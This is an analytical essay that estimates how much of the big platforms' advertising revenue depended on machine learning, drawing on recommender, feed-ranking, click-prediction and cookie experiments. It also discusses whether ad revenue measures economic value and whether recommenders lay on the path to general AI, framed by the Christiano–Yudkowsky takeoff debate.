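Recommendations prompt some new purchases as well as diverting ones that people would have made anyway. The impersonal homepage showed far more groceries and furniture, and people then searched for more of these, often with vague queries, as if they had just thought of buying something. The homepage showed 90% fewer products in categories such as clothing, where people seem to have used search to find what they already had in mind.

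The experiment lasted only part of one ordinary day in the summer of 2019. Over a longer period, some customers might have given up on the site, or Alibaba might have designed a better non-personalized homepage. The figures also measure the sellers' sales, not Alibaba's own revenue.

Company claims about recommenders are weaker evidence than these experiments. The best known is that Netflix's recommender was worth more than $1 billion a year in 2015. Aridor and colleagues describe this figure as the value of matrix factorisation over ranking by popularity, so it at least involves a comparison. Zielnicki and colleagues report Netflix's internal estimates that returning from the 2025 system to matrix factorisation would cost a similar amount. But outsiders cannot check how Netflix converted viewing into money. Claims about the share of YouTube's viewing or Amazon's sales that comes from recommendations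 are weaker still, because they include no comparison with another system.

### Facebook's feed without ranking

In February 2018 a Facebook researcher almost entirely switched off the ranking of the News Feed for 0.05% of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported the test from leaked documents, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes the main results. Engagement dropped significantly, and these users hid 50% more posts. But Facebook made more money from them, because they scrolled further to find something interesting and saw more advertisements.

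On this evidence, ranking the feed reduced Facebook's revenue. It is hard to believe that this would hold in the long run, since people annoyed by an unranked feed may eventually stop opening it. Facebook went on ranking its feed, so its managers presumably expected to lose money without ranking. In another internal document, published by Gizmodo, an employee wrote that "usage and engagement immediately drops" wherever ranking is disabled. This seems to conflict with the extra scrolling in the 2018 test, unless the employee was measuring something else.

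The test also reportedly removed machine learning only from the ordering of posts. The models that chose advertisements presumably kept running. If so, the extra revenue came partly from those models, which had more advertising slots to fill.

### Search advertising without click prediction

Until early 2007 Yahoo ranked its search advertisements by bid alone, while Google also took click rates into account. CNN Money's *Yahoo, still striving for relevance* (2007) quotes an estimate by Citigroup analyst Mark Mahaney that Google made 4.5 to 5 cents per search and Yahoo only 2.5 to 3, which is between a third and a half less. If the ranking rule explained the whole gap, up to half of Google's search revenue would have depended on predicting clicks. But the companies differed in other ways too, and more advertisers competing for each keyword would also have raised Google's prices.

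Yahoo switched to ranking advertisements by bid and quality in the United States on February 5, 2007. FloorDaily's *Yahoo!’s New Model Improves on Click-Through Rates* gives figures from comScore, which tracked a million American internet users. Clicks on search advertisements, as a share of all searches, rose by 5% in the first week.

Chen's *New data from Yahoo's ad system* reports figures from the advertising agency Avenue A, whose average click rate rose by 10% while its average price per click fell by 6%. Multiplying the two (1.10 × 0.94) suggests that Yahoo earned about 3% more each time it showed an advertisement. This estimate is rough because the agency's averages are not fully consistent. The cost of winning a customer rose by 6%, although the changes in price per click and in the share of clicks that led to a purchase imply a fall of about 1%.

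These are before-and-after comparisons with no group of users who kept the old system, and advertisers had hardly had time to change their bids. International Business Times reported that Yahoo's finance chief had forecast double-digit growth in revenue per search for the second half of 2007. Even that might have left Yahoo well behind Google, since it needed to earn at least 50% more per search to catch up. The ranking rule probably explained only part of the gap.

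The early gain may have been small partly because Yahoo's old system did more than rank advertisements by bid. According to UC Davis' *A Look Back*, Overture, which Yahoo had bought, had editors filter the advertisements before it ranked them. *A Look Back* also explains that the value of including click rates depends on how bids and relevance are correlated. If the highest bidders also have the advertisements that people most want to click on, both rules choose the same winners. The new rule earns much more only when irrelevant advertisers bid high, like advertiser A in the earlier example.

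Yahoo could also have achieved some of its gain without machine learning, because the new quality scores drew on each advertisement's past performance, which a company can simply count.

It is harder to find out how much revenue neural networks added to search advertising, because published work on click models mostly measures accuracy. *Click prediction boosting via Bayesian hyperparameter optimization based ensemble learning pipelines* (2022) reports that Ling and colleagues compared eight combined models for search advertising and found that a neural network boosted with decision trees did best. *Genie* (2018) describes a tool for simulating changes to the advertising auctions on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The tool's click predictions for desktop searches improved little after about three million training examples. This suggests diminishing returns to more data for one fairly uniform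 kind of traffic, but it does not show how much money a better model would earn.

### Losing the data

Several larger experiments measured what happens when companies have less data about their users but keep running their models. The results show the value of the data, although people sometimes cite them as the value of AI in advertising.

Suppose a website earns $100 with tracking data and a neural network. It earns $90 with the same data and a simple rule, such as showing shoe advertisements to people who have looked at shoes. Without the data it earns $65, whichever method it uses. Someone who saw only that removing the data lost $35 might credit all of it to machine learning, although the simple rule would have earned $25 of it and the network added only the other $10.

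*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on the live campaigns of more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta normally used data about purchases on the advertisers' websites to find people likely to buy. For a small part of each campaign, it instead looked for people likely to click, an action it could observe on its own platform. Under both methods, the researchers withheld the advertisements from some users at random to see how many customers would have bought without seeing them.

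With purchase data, the median cost of one extra customer was $38.16, so $1,000 bought about 26.2 customers. Without the data, the median advertiser got 6.2 fewer for the same money, which raised the cost per customer by 31%, to $49.93. An earlier draft, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*, put the increase at 37%. Small advertisers lost more than large ones. Meta used machine learning in both cases and changed only what it predicted.

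Apple made much of this data harder to collect in 2021, when it began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. Wernerfelt and colleagues cite analysts' estimate that the major advertising platforms lost more than $140 billion in combined market value afterwards. Market value reflects investors' guesses about many years of future profit, so we cannot compare this loss with a year's revenue.

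Outside Meta, most of the evidence is about third-party cookies, the small files that let advertising companies recognise the same browser on different websites. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du, studied Americans who had opted out of advertising based on their behaviour. Advertisements shown to them earned 52% less than comparable ones, a loss of about $8.58 per person. The comparison accounted for possible differences in the websites they visited, according to AdExchanger's *Marketing Professor Garrett Johnson Wants You To Know*. These users saw only 0.23% of the advertisements shown, and they tended to be more technically sophisticated.

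Google avoided this problem by disabling cookies at random. According to AdExchanger, publishers lost 52% of their revenue on average, and news publishers lost 62%. *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?*, by Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, studied a later experiment in Chrome, using more than 200 million advertisements on over 5,000 publishers' sites. Removing cookies reduced revenue by about 35%, and by 66% in the European Union, according to Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*. Google's intended replacement for cookies recovered only about 4% of the loss.

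These percentages probably overstate the loss if everyone's cookies disappeared. While most users still have cookies, advertisers can bid less for unknown users and spend the money on people they recognise. If they could recognise nobody, they would spend some of that money on unknown users again. Cookies also matter most on ordinary websites, and Google's Network business, which sells ads there, brought in only about 9% of the $356 billion. On a search page, people type in what they are looking for, so advertisers need to know less about them.

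### From percentages to dollars

| What replaced the usual system | Who was studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The recommender as it was when the test began | 8.6 million Netflix subscribers, 60 days (Aridor and colleagues) | The updated version gained 0.37% in viewing hours |
| Matrix factorisation | 2 million Netflix users, simulated (Zielnicki and colleagues) | 4% less engagement |
| Popular titles for everyone | Same simulation | 12% less engagement |
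| Random titles | Same simulation | 16% less engagement |
| Homepage without personal data | 555,800 Alibaba customers (Yuan and colleagues) | Homepage sales down 81%, homepage and search together down about 5% |
| Almost no feed ranking | 0.05% of Facebook users (Techdirt) | Less engagement, more advertising revenue |
| Ranking by bid alone | Yahoo before and after its 2007 change (Chen) | Adding quality raised revenue per advertisement shown by roughly 3% |
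| Purchase data removed, models kept | 70,000 Meta advertisers (Wernerfelt and colleagues) | 31% higher cost per extra customer |
| Cookies removed | Chrome users on 5,000 publishers' sites (Gu and colleagues) | 35% less publisher revenue |

On revenue of $356 billion, a dependence of 5% is about $18 billion, 10% is about $36 billion and 50% is about $178 billion.

The 5% figure applies to a comparison of the deep learning of 2021 with the simple machine learning of about ten years earlier. It rests mainly on Netflix's 4%, which measures engagement with a recommender that had been improved for four more years. Advertising could depend more on good models than Netflix does, because predictions affect prices as well as what people see. But even 5% comes to nearly three times Google's revenue in 2005.

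The 10% figure fits when machine learning is compared with popularity, past click counts and hand-written rules. Netflix's loss under popularity ranking was slightly larger than 10%, and Alibaba's combined loss was about half as large. This comparison comes closest to what people usually mean when they ask how much machine learning was worth, because a company without machine learning would still have counted clicks and matched keywords.

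A dependence of 50% is plausible for a company that loses nearly all its ability to choose advertisements for particular people, including the data it would need for a simple rule. Some cookie experiments found losses of that size, but only on ordinary websites. The 50% figure is hard to defend for the whole $356 billion, because $149 billion came from Google's search and other properties, where the choice of advertisement depends largely on keywords. If Meta, YouTube and Google's Network had lost half their revenue, and Amazon's advertising and the rest of Google's had lost 10%, the total loss would have been about $106 billion, or 30%.

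Keeping the previous year's model would have cost much less. If two months of updates add 0.2% to 0.4%, as the Netflix experiment suggests, a year of them adds 1% to 2%. That would be roughly $4–8 billion of advertising revenue, easily enough to explain why Google might have dozens of engineers working on one click model.

### Gains taken from rivals

These dollar figures assume that each company's loss would also be a loss to the three companies together. Suppose advertisers have $100 to spend and split it evenly between two equally good platforms. If either platform alone went back to an older model, it would lose $10 to the other. Two separate experiments would therefore find a total of $20 of revenue that depends on machine learning. But if both platforms went back at the same time, advertisers would have no reason to move their money, and neither platform would lose anything.

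Much the same could happen to the $36 billion. If Google dropped its learned models, some of its advertisers would go to Meta and Amazon, and that money would still be part of the $356 billion. Viewers also have limited time, so an hour YouTube gains from a better recommender may be one that Facebook or Netflix loses. Wernerfelt and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own results, which predict what happens when one advertiser stops using purchase data, not when all of them stop at once.

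Even an experiment within one company can overstate how much revenue a new model adds. Suppose an advertiser has a fixed budget of $100 a day, and a platform tries a new model on half its users. If the new model finds better places for the advertisement, the advertiser might spend $60 on that half and $40 on the other, instead of $50 on each. The new model would appear to earn 50% more, although the platform's total revenue is still $100.

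An industry-wide loss could also be larger than the experiments suggest. If every platform had shown badly chosen advertisements and dull feeds for ten years, fewer people might have used them, and more advertisers might have stayed with newspapers and television. An experiment lasting one day or two months cannot measure this effect, because its users and advertisers arrived while the better models were running.

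## Whether advertising revenue measures economic impact

In September 2021, one of Yudkowsky's reasons for distrusting revenue was that "earnable income is not the same as the gains from trade". The gains from trade are how much better off the buyer and seller are, in total, from trading. Suppose a tool costs $5 a month to run and is worth $100 a month to a programmer. The gain is $95 a month, even if competition pushes the price down towards $5.

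Advertising revenue can understate the value of the technology, but it can also overstate it, because an advertisement affects people other than its buyer and seller. Suppose two yarn shops have 100 customers each, and each shop spends $20 a week on advertisements to win customers from the other. If the advertisements are equally good, both shops still have 100 customers. The platform earns $40 a week although nobody buys more yarn, and neither shop can stop advertising on its own without losing business.

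### Old money in new places

If machine learning had made advertising far more valuable, businesses might have spent a growing share of their income on it. People in the industry often say that advertising's share of GDP hardly changes, though they disagree about its size. A 2014 Bloomberg article put American advertising at about 1% of GDP since the 1920s, while Younger's *Zuck Says AI Will Make Advertising So Good Its Share of GDP* puts it at around 2% over the same period. The figures probably differ because some definitions of advertising include agency fees and promotions, while others include only what media companies receive.

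*Aggregate Advertising Expenditure in the U.S. Economy* (Silk and Berndt, 2020) compares several of these series. Advertising expenses on corporate tax returns peaked at 2.4% of GDP in 2000, and a series from the advertising agency McCann Erickson peaked at 2.3% that year. Both later fell below 2%. The share was much less stable before 1960. By one estimate from the period, advertising was more than 4% of national income in the 1920s, 1.5% in 1945 and just under 3% in 1957.

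So total advertising grew no faster than the American economy, and by these measures more slowly, in the years when Google and Facebook became large. Digital advertising started in 1996 and made up almost 48% of American media companies' advertising revenue by 2018. Newspapers' share fell from 37% in 1980 to 4% in 2018, and magazines' share fell from 12% to 3%. Television's share was 28% in both 1996 and 2018. Much of the digital companies' revenue therefore probably replaced spending on other media.

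ITEP, an American tax policy institute, estimates that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon sold about $250 billion of advertising in the United States in 2025, or 56% of the national total. That implies a total of about $446 billion, or roughly 1.5% of GDP. The definitions differ too much for a close comparison with 2000, but there is no sign that American businesses now spend an unusually large share of national income on advertising.

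Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026) reports that global advertising revenue is at its highest share of GDP since the advertising company WPP Media began tracking it in 1999. WPP Media (2026) forecast $1.08 trillion of advertising revenue for 2025, a little over 0.9% of world output. Axios dates the rise to the pandemic, when brands spent more on advertising to justify higher prices to consumers. It also mentions better measurement of digital advertisements and the millions of small businesses that can now advertise. Machine learning may have contributed to both, but the record came well after machine learning first became central to advertising.

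Advertising's usefulness can change even if its share of GDP is stable. People spend a much smaller part of their income on lighting than they did when they used candles, but they have far more light. In a paper on Maryland's proposed digital advertising tax, the Progressive Policy Institute calculated that digital advertising prices had fallen by 42% since 2010. At that price, the same budget buys about 72% more advertising (1/0.58 ≈ 1.72). The institute thinks the falling price is why advertising's share of GDP declined. This is hard to check for earlier years because official American statistics on digital advertising prices only begin in 2010.

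In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg predicted that AI would make advertising a meaningfully larger share of world GDP. Younger doubts this because people can notice only so many advertisements and have only so much money to spend, and because a century of better advertising has not raised the share so far. He suggests the share might rise if Meta used AI to produce entertainment and handle customer service for its advertisers, and charged for both as advertising. Meta's revenue would then grow partly because work that other companies used to do was now counted as advertising.

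### Advertisements that sold almost nothing

The clearest evidence that a large company can waste money on search advertising comes from eBay. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports experiments in which eBay stopped buying search advertisements and measured what it lost.

In the first experiment, in 2012, eBay stopped paying for advertisements on Yahoo and Microsoft searches that included the word "eBay", but kept buying them on Google for comparison. About 99.5% of the clicks it would have paid for came anyway, through the ordinary link to eBay further down the page, because people who typed the company's name were already trying to reach its site.

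The second experiment covered searches that did not mention eBay, such as the names of products. For about two months, eBay stopped this advertising in roughly 30% of US regions and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. Sales barely fell. The advertisements persuaded some new and infrequent customers to buy, but most of the money went on clicks by frequent customers, who would have bought about as much without the advertisements. The researchers estimated a return of −63%, so eBay got back about 37 cents for every dollar it spent.

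Without an experiment, eBay's advertising would have looked very profitable. People who are about to buy a guitar tend to search for guitars and click on guitar advertisements, so sales and clicks go up together even if the advertisements cause no sales. Similarly, a loyal eBay customer who searches for eBay is very likely to click on its advertisement, so even a perfectly accurate click model can help to sell eBay a visit it would have had for free.

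eBay was an unusual advertiser, since almost every American internet user already knew about it. A new yarn shop has much more to gain from appearing at the top of the search results. In the experiments on Meta's advertisers, the median advertiser gained customers it would not otherwise have had. Those experiments can't show whether the customers would otherwise have bought from a rival, which is what matters for total output.

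### The value of free products

The argument that advertising revenue understates economic impact starts from the fact that people pay nothing for search engines and feeds, so a household's use of Google adds nothing directly to GDP. Someone replying to Gwern's list of deep learning products made the related point that most of them improved intermediate goods, which businesses use to make other things. Gwern answered that some of the products, such as translation, are often final goods. However, a better free translator still adds nothing to household spending.

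ITEP describes advertising-funded services as two transactions: a business buys an advertisement, and a consumer exchanges attention and personal data for a search result or a video. A Netflix subscription appears in GDP as household spending, but if the same film is funded by advertising, it appears only through the prices of the advertised goods.

Economists have tried to value these products by asking how much people would need to be paid to give them up. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers did this with large online surveys, published in 2019. They offered each person a choice between keeping a product and giving it up for a stated sum, and varied the sum from person to person. In 2017, the sum at which half of the people would give up a product for a year was $17,530 for all search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for digital maps and $322 for social media.

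For Facebook, the researchers made some of the choices real, and a few participants who agreed to leave received the money only if they stayed off the site for a month. The median user wanted about $48 to do this, which would be $576 over a year. Facebook was then earning less than $100 a year from a typical user in the United States and Canada. On these numbers, its revenue was a small fraction of what the product was worth to its users.

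These estimates are rough. The annual price for Facebook is higher than the $322 that people wanted for giving up all social media, including Facebook. This is partly because the Facebook experiment included only its users, but it also suggests that the answers depend a lot on how researchers ask. The $17,530 figure for search came from hypothetical choices, so nobody had to turn down real money, though people may really be unable to imagine working without a search engine. That figure was more than half of the median American's income, and multiplying it by about 250 million adults gives $4.4 trillion, or 22% of American GDP in 2017.

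Comparing the full value that users get from search with GDP is misleading. GDP counts bread at its price, even though a hungry person would pay far more for it. A fair comparison would also count the full value of bread, water and electricity, and search would look much smaller beside that total.

Leonard Nakamura, Jon Samuels and Rachel Soloveichik, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, used a method closer to ordinary GDP accounting. They treated free content as barter, in which people receive content in return for looking at advertising, and valued it by the spending that supports it rather than by how much people would miss it. Counting free content this way raised estimated growth in American output from 2005 to 2015 to 1.53% a year, from 1.42% in the official figures. The difference of 0.11 percentage points adds up to about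 1% of GDP over the decade. A decline in free print content, such as newspapers, over the same period made the difference smaller.

A correction of 1% and a survey value of 22% of GDP are compatible because they measure different things. The correction is roughly what it costs to supply free content, and the survey value is how much worse off people say they would be without search. The correction is more relevant to a forecast of output growth.

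### Products that users might be better off without

Both methods assume that people benefit from what they choose to use. In a study published in 2020, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow tested this assumption by paying a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The median user wanted about $100 to leave for four weeks, roughly twice the monthly figure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found.

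People who deactivated Facebook gained about an hour a day, and they spent more time with friends and family and watching television alone. They knew less about the news, but held less polarised political views and reported being slightly happier. Afterwards they used Facebook less than the comparison group and wanted up to 14% less money to leave it again. Some of the original $100 therefore seems to have come from habit, or from a mistaken idea of what life without Facebook would be like. Most of the value remained, however, so the experiment supports reducing the survey figures but not discarding them.

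Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jimenez and Christopher Roth raised a more serious problem in 2023. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave a social network for four weeks while everyone else stayed. On average, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. The researchers then asked about a plan in which the other students at their university would leave too. On average, TikTok users would pay $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included, and Instagram users would pay $10.

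A student can want $59 to leave TikTok mainly because being the only one not on it is unpleasant. The usual method counts that $59 as a benefit of TikTok, although the same student would prefer that TikTok did not exist. This objection probably applies much less to search engines, since nobody feels left out because other people use Google. It therefore matters least for search engines, which have the largest of the survey values.

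All of these studies value a whole product, and machine learning is only part of it. Someone who wants $17,530 to give up search for a year might want only $50 to go back to Google's results from 2014, before it added deep learning. Turning off Facebook also removes access to friends, photographs and event invitations, which people would still have with a chronological feed. No participant in these experiments could keep the product and give up only the learned ranking, so the results don't measure the value of the ranking alone.

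### Google's share of the American economy

Christiano remarked in 2021 that Google was already 1% of the US economy. This is correct if it means that Alphabet's worldwide revenue was about 1% of US GDP. That year, its revenue was $257.6 billion and US GDP was about $23.6 trillion. But only 46% of the revenue came from the US.

A better comparison uses value added, which is a company's revenue minus what it buys from other companies, because GDP is the sum of value added across the economy. Adding up companies' revenue can count the same dollar several times. In 2021, for example, Alphabet paid $45.6 billion to the sites that showed its advertisements and to companies, such as phone makers, that sent it searches. The recipients counted that money as revenue too.

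Alphabet does not publish its value added, but it can be estimated by adding operating profit, depreciation and pay. Operating profit was $78.7 billion and depreciation about $12 billion. If Alphabet's roughly 146,000 employees cost $300,000 each on average, close to the median pay the company reported, pay comes to about $44 billion. The total is then around $135 billion.

| Measure of Alphabet's size, 2021 | $ billion | Share of US GDP |
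|---|---|---|
| Worldwide revenue | 258 | 1.1% |
| Worldwide advertising revenue | 209 | 0.9% |
| Revenue from the United States | 118 | 0.5% |
| Worldwide value added, estimated | about 135 | 0.6% |
| US value added, if its share matches that of revenue | about 62 | 0.3% |

The last row is probably too low, because Alphabet did much of its engineering in the United States and sold the results abroad. A fair estimate of its contribution to American GDP would be 0.3% to 0.6%. A factor of two or three makes little difference to Christiano's point about how concentrated an AI industry might be, but it matters to any argument that uses the 1% figure to show that AI was already a noticeable part of the economy.

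It is easy to mistakenly compare worldwide revenue with American GDP. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives 2023 advertising revenue as 0.85% of US GDP for Alphabet, 0.47% for Meta and 0.17% for Amazon, or 1.49% altogether. It also reports that *The Rise of Digital Advertising and Its Economic Implications* (Le and Marto, 2024) estimates all digital advertising in the United States at no more than 1.1% of GDP. Three companies can't have sold more than the whole market, so their figures must include sales in other countries.

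### Compared with what gradualists predicted

Christiano's test is about world output, which was roughly $97 trillion in 2021. Google, Meta and Amazon earned $356 billion from advertising, or 0.37% of that, and the $36 billion that might have depended on machine learning was about 0.04%. Even if all $356 billion had been new output since 2005, it would have added about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth. Counting free content makes the effect larger, but the resulting correction to American growth, 0.11 points, is still far smaller than the 16 extra points of annual growth needed for output to double in four years.

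The survey values are the only numbers here that are close to the right scale. If search had added the equivalent of 22% of GDP over twenty years, that would be about one percentage point a year. A gradualist could then say that AI had already transformed people's lives in a way that GDP doesn't record. But most of that value would come from having a searchable internet at all, and Google built its search engine well before it used much machine learning to rank results.

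Advertising also lacked the breadth that Christiano expected. He predicted that AI would gradually become more valuable in many industries, and when Yudkowsky asked where there was room for this, he listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. He also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in one year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said such growth would look like the start of Christiano's forecast coming true if it clearly came from AI, but he wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic. That exclusion proved sensible, because world output grew by about 6% in 2021 after shrinking by about 3% in 2020, and advertising models had very little to do with either change.

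AI later became easier to see in the growth figures because companies were investing in it. Patro and Rubinton (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, find that investment in AI-related categories contributed significantly to American growth in the first nine months of 2025. GDP includes this spending whether or not the investment pays off.

A gradualist can still answer that 2021 was too early to expect much. If AI's contribution had been 0.04% of world output and had then tripled every year, it would have passed 1% in about three years. Growing at 25% a year, as Google's advertising revenue had been, it would have taken more than fourteen years.

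## Whether these systems lay on the path to general AI

Click models and recommenders could have been on the path to general AI in two ways. They might have used the techniques that general AI needs, which would make them early and weak forms of it. Or they might have contributed without being early forms of it, by providing money, chips and trained people for research that used other techniques.

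Yudkowsky's condition is about technique, since it requires that people have already invested in the particular technology that becomes dangerous. A gradualist therefore cannot meet it with advertising revenue just by showing that advertising paid for the research.

### Where the parameters were

*Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Mudigere, Hao and colleagues, 2021) describes three models that Meta used in its products. The largest had 12 trillion parameters, about 70 times as many as the 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). Yet the recommender could only predict how people would react to an item, while GPT-3 could draft an essay, translate a sentence or answer a history question.

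As in DLRM, nearly all of the recommender's parameters were in lookup tables, with a row of numbers for each user, page or post. A few of its tables had about ten billion rows of 256 numbers, or roughly 2.6 trillion parameters each. The network that processed these numbers had seven layers with an average width of 490, so it had fewer than two million parameters.

The model used a row only when the prediction involved that row's user or item. On average, it read 20 rows from each table per prediction. If it had 40 tables, one prediction would use about 200,000 of the 12 trillion numbers, and the rest would describe other people and posts.

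This is why a recommender can have an enormous number of parameters without being able to do much. A table with one row of 256 numbers for each of a billion users has 256 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but it contains only descriptions of those users' tastes. Adding another billion users would double the parameters without enabling the model to do anything new.

GPT-3's parameters are mostly in dense layers, so almost all of them are used to process every word fragment. Each is used in about one multiplication and one addition, so a fragment takes roughly 350 billion operations. The 12-trillion-parameter recommender did 5 million operations for each pairing of a user with an item, and the one of Meta's three models that did the most calculation did 638 million. GPT-3 therefore did about 550 times as much calculation per fragment as that model did per pairing, and 70,000 times as much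 as the recommender with the most parameters.

| | Largest recommender | Heaviest recommender | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 12 trillion | 793 billion | 175 billion |
| Where nearly all of them are | Lookup tables | Lookup tables | Dense layers |
| Operations per example | 5 million | 638 million | About 350 billion |
| One example | A user and an item | A user and an item | A word fragment |
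| What it predicts | The user's reaction | The user's reaction | The next fragment |

Recommenders did so little calculation partly because they had to be quick. According to *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation*, Facebook allowed tens to hundreds of milliseconds for each request, and each request involved many posts. If a model missed the deadline, the system stopped the job and the recommendations got worse. Commercial pressure therefore favoured models that stored a lot of information about users but did very little calculation with it, which is close to the opposite of what made language models capable.

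### What the models learned

Language models and click models learn by nearly the same rule. A language model gives a probability to every fragment of text that could come next, and its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that did. With only two possible outcomes, click and no click, this is the log loss that Google used for its click models in 2013.

But a click provides much less information than a word. If people click 5% of the time, learning whether someone clicked provides about 0.29 bits of information on average. Learning which of 100,000 word fragments came next could provide up to 16.6 bits. Real text provides less because some fragments are far more common than others, but it still provides much more than a click.

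Companies could make up for this with the amount of data they had. Zhai, Liao and colleagues at Meta (2024) note in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* that GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens over one or two months. They estimate that a large recommender has to process a few orders of magnitude more than that every day. So a shortage of data doesn't explain why recommenders stayed narrow.

A better explanation is that predicting text and predicting clicks require a model to learn different things. Text includes chemistry lessons, legal arguments and computer programs, and a model that can follow an argument will be better at predicting its next line. Predicting clicks mostly requires learning what people like, so a recommender could process a trillion clicks on chemistry videos without learning any chemistry.

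GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a description or a few examples, with no further training. Meta's recommenders could not do this. A language model has a fixed vocabulary, and a word like "yarn" means much the same in every document, whereas a recommender's vocabulary consists of billions of users and items and changes all the time. Item 48,213 on Facebook is different from item 48,213 on Alibaba, so what a model has learned about one is useless for the other.

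Zhai and colleagues tested how well information about items' content can replace records of users' behaviour. They had several models pick 100 items for a user and measured how often the picks included the item the user went on to choose. A conventional recommender succeeded 29.0% of the time. A newer model succeeded 35.6% of the time using only records of past interactions, but 11.6% using only information about the items' content. At least in this system, content information was a poor substitute for those records.

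Newer recommenders can apply some of what they learn to new areas. *RecGPT* (2025) describes a model that makes recommendations in areas it was not trained on and gets better at this with more training data. The model generalizes across catalogues, but it still only makes recommendations.

The comparison of techniques favours Yudkowsky. Making a 2021 click model bigger in the usual way would not have produced GPT-3. Gradualists can fairly answer that both used embeddings, layered networks and gradient descent, but so did programs for recognising cats, and sharing these tools doesn't show that progress in one area predicts progress in another.

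### Translation and search

Machine translation is a better example for gradualists. Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French.

To translate "she fished from the bank" into French, a program must work out that "bank" means the side of a river. An attention layer has a list of numbers for each word. It compares each list with all the others and mixes in the ones that match best, so the numbers for "bank" come to include some of those for "fished". A Transformer handles all the words in a sentence at once during training, instead of one at a time as earlier translation networks did, so it makes much better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel.

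OpenAI used this design for its first GPT model in 2018. Google used it for BERT the same year and added BERT to its search engine in 2019. Work on an ordinary commercial problem led to the main component of much more general systems within about three years, and ordinary products used that component well before it became powerful. This is roughly what Christiano would expect.

Revenue within Google was a poor guide to the research that mattered most for general AI. That research was on translation, which Google gave away, so it earned almost nothing directly. Google's ad click model earned a great deal but still did not use attention in 2022. BERT is a partial exception, since better search results bring people to a page with advertisements on it. But search was already making tens of billions of dollars a year before BERT existed.

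### What the chips were for

Recommendation took about 79% of the computing cycles that Facebook's trained models used in 2019. Table lookups alone took nearly 15%, about 20 times as much as recurrent networks, which were then a standard way to process language.

These computers were also mostly the wrong kind for language models. Facebook ran its recommenders on ordinary Intel processors. A lookup does about 0.25 arithmetic operations per byte of memory it reads, compared with 18 for a dense layer, so a chip that is very fast at arithmetic would spend most of its time waiting for data from memory. Spending on recommendation in 2019 therefore did little to build up a stock of chips that could train a language model.

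*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's first AI chip, the TPU, which the company had used since 2015. In July 2016, multilayer perceptrons accounted for 61% of the deployed chips' work, recurrent networks for 29%, and convolutional networks for 5%. The paper's examples include RankBrain from Google Search, part of Google Translate, and AlphaGo. It gives no figure for advertising.

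Google had discussed special chips since 2006, but had decided that the few programs that could use them ran almost for free on spare capacity. It changed its mind in 2013, when engineers calculated that speech recognition would require twice as many data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google was already earning tens of billions of dollars a year from advertising, but predicting clicks had not given it a reason to design a chip.

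Google's $130 million order of Nvidia chips, around 2014, seems similar. According to Gwern, deep learning was then mostly useful for images, and neural translation was starting to look inevitable. Google paid much more for DeepMind, which had no advertising product when Google bought it in 2014. In these cases, advertising revenue paid for AI that was wanted for other uses.

Recommendation became a reason to buy suitable chips a few years later. Mudigere and colleagues moved the training of Meta's recommenders from ordinary processors to 128 Nvidia graphics chips, which made training about 40 times as fast for one of the models. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was later short of chips for Reels, its short-video service, while trying to catch up with TikTok. He said the company ordered enough for Reels and the feed, then doubled the order in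 case another use came up that it could not yet foresee, which turned out to be language models.

This story can support either side. Companies with large stocks of chips can copy each other's advances quickly, which makes it harder for one group to get far ahead, as Christiano would expect. But a company could also use chips it bought for ranking videos for a single large training run. Its spending on general AI would then jump, even though its total spending on chips had risen smoothly for years.

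### Paying for general AI

Advertising now pays for a large research programme at Meta. MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) reports that advertising brought in $50.1 billion of the quarter's $51.2 billion in revenue. In his remarks on those results, Zuckerberg said he was "very focused on establishing Meta as the leading frontier AI lab" (Meta, 2025).

A year later Meta was spending more than it took in. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports capital spending of $34.9 billion and free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Meta planned to spend $135–145 billion that year, about seven times as much as in 2021. Few companies without an advertising business of this size could afford that. Some of the equipment also serves advertising, so the total overstates what Meta spends on general AI.

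Meta is also a useful test of the idea that recommenders were an early form of general AI. It had some of the largest recommenders and years of experience with them. If this experience had carried over, Meta should have been among the first to build leading language models. According to Gerut, it released its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026, more than six years after GPT-3. Skill at recommendation was clearly not enough to put Meta among the first, but this is only moderate evidence against the idea, because companies fall behind for many reasons, including bad management.

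OpenAI, by contrast, started in 2015 as a non-profit that relied on donors and had no feed, search engine or advertising business. In 2019 it received $1 billion from Microsoft, which made most of its money from software and cloud computing. OpenAI then built GPT-3, so a laboratory did not need advertising revenue or experience with click models to take the lead.

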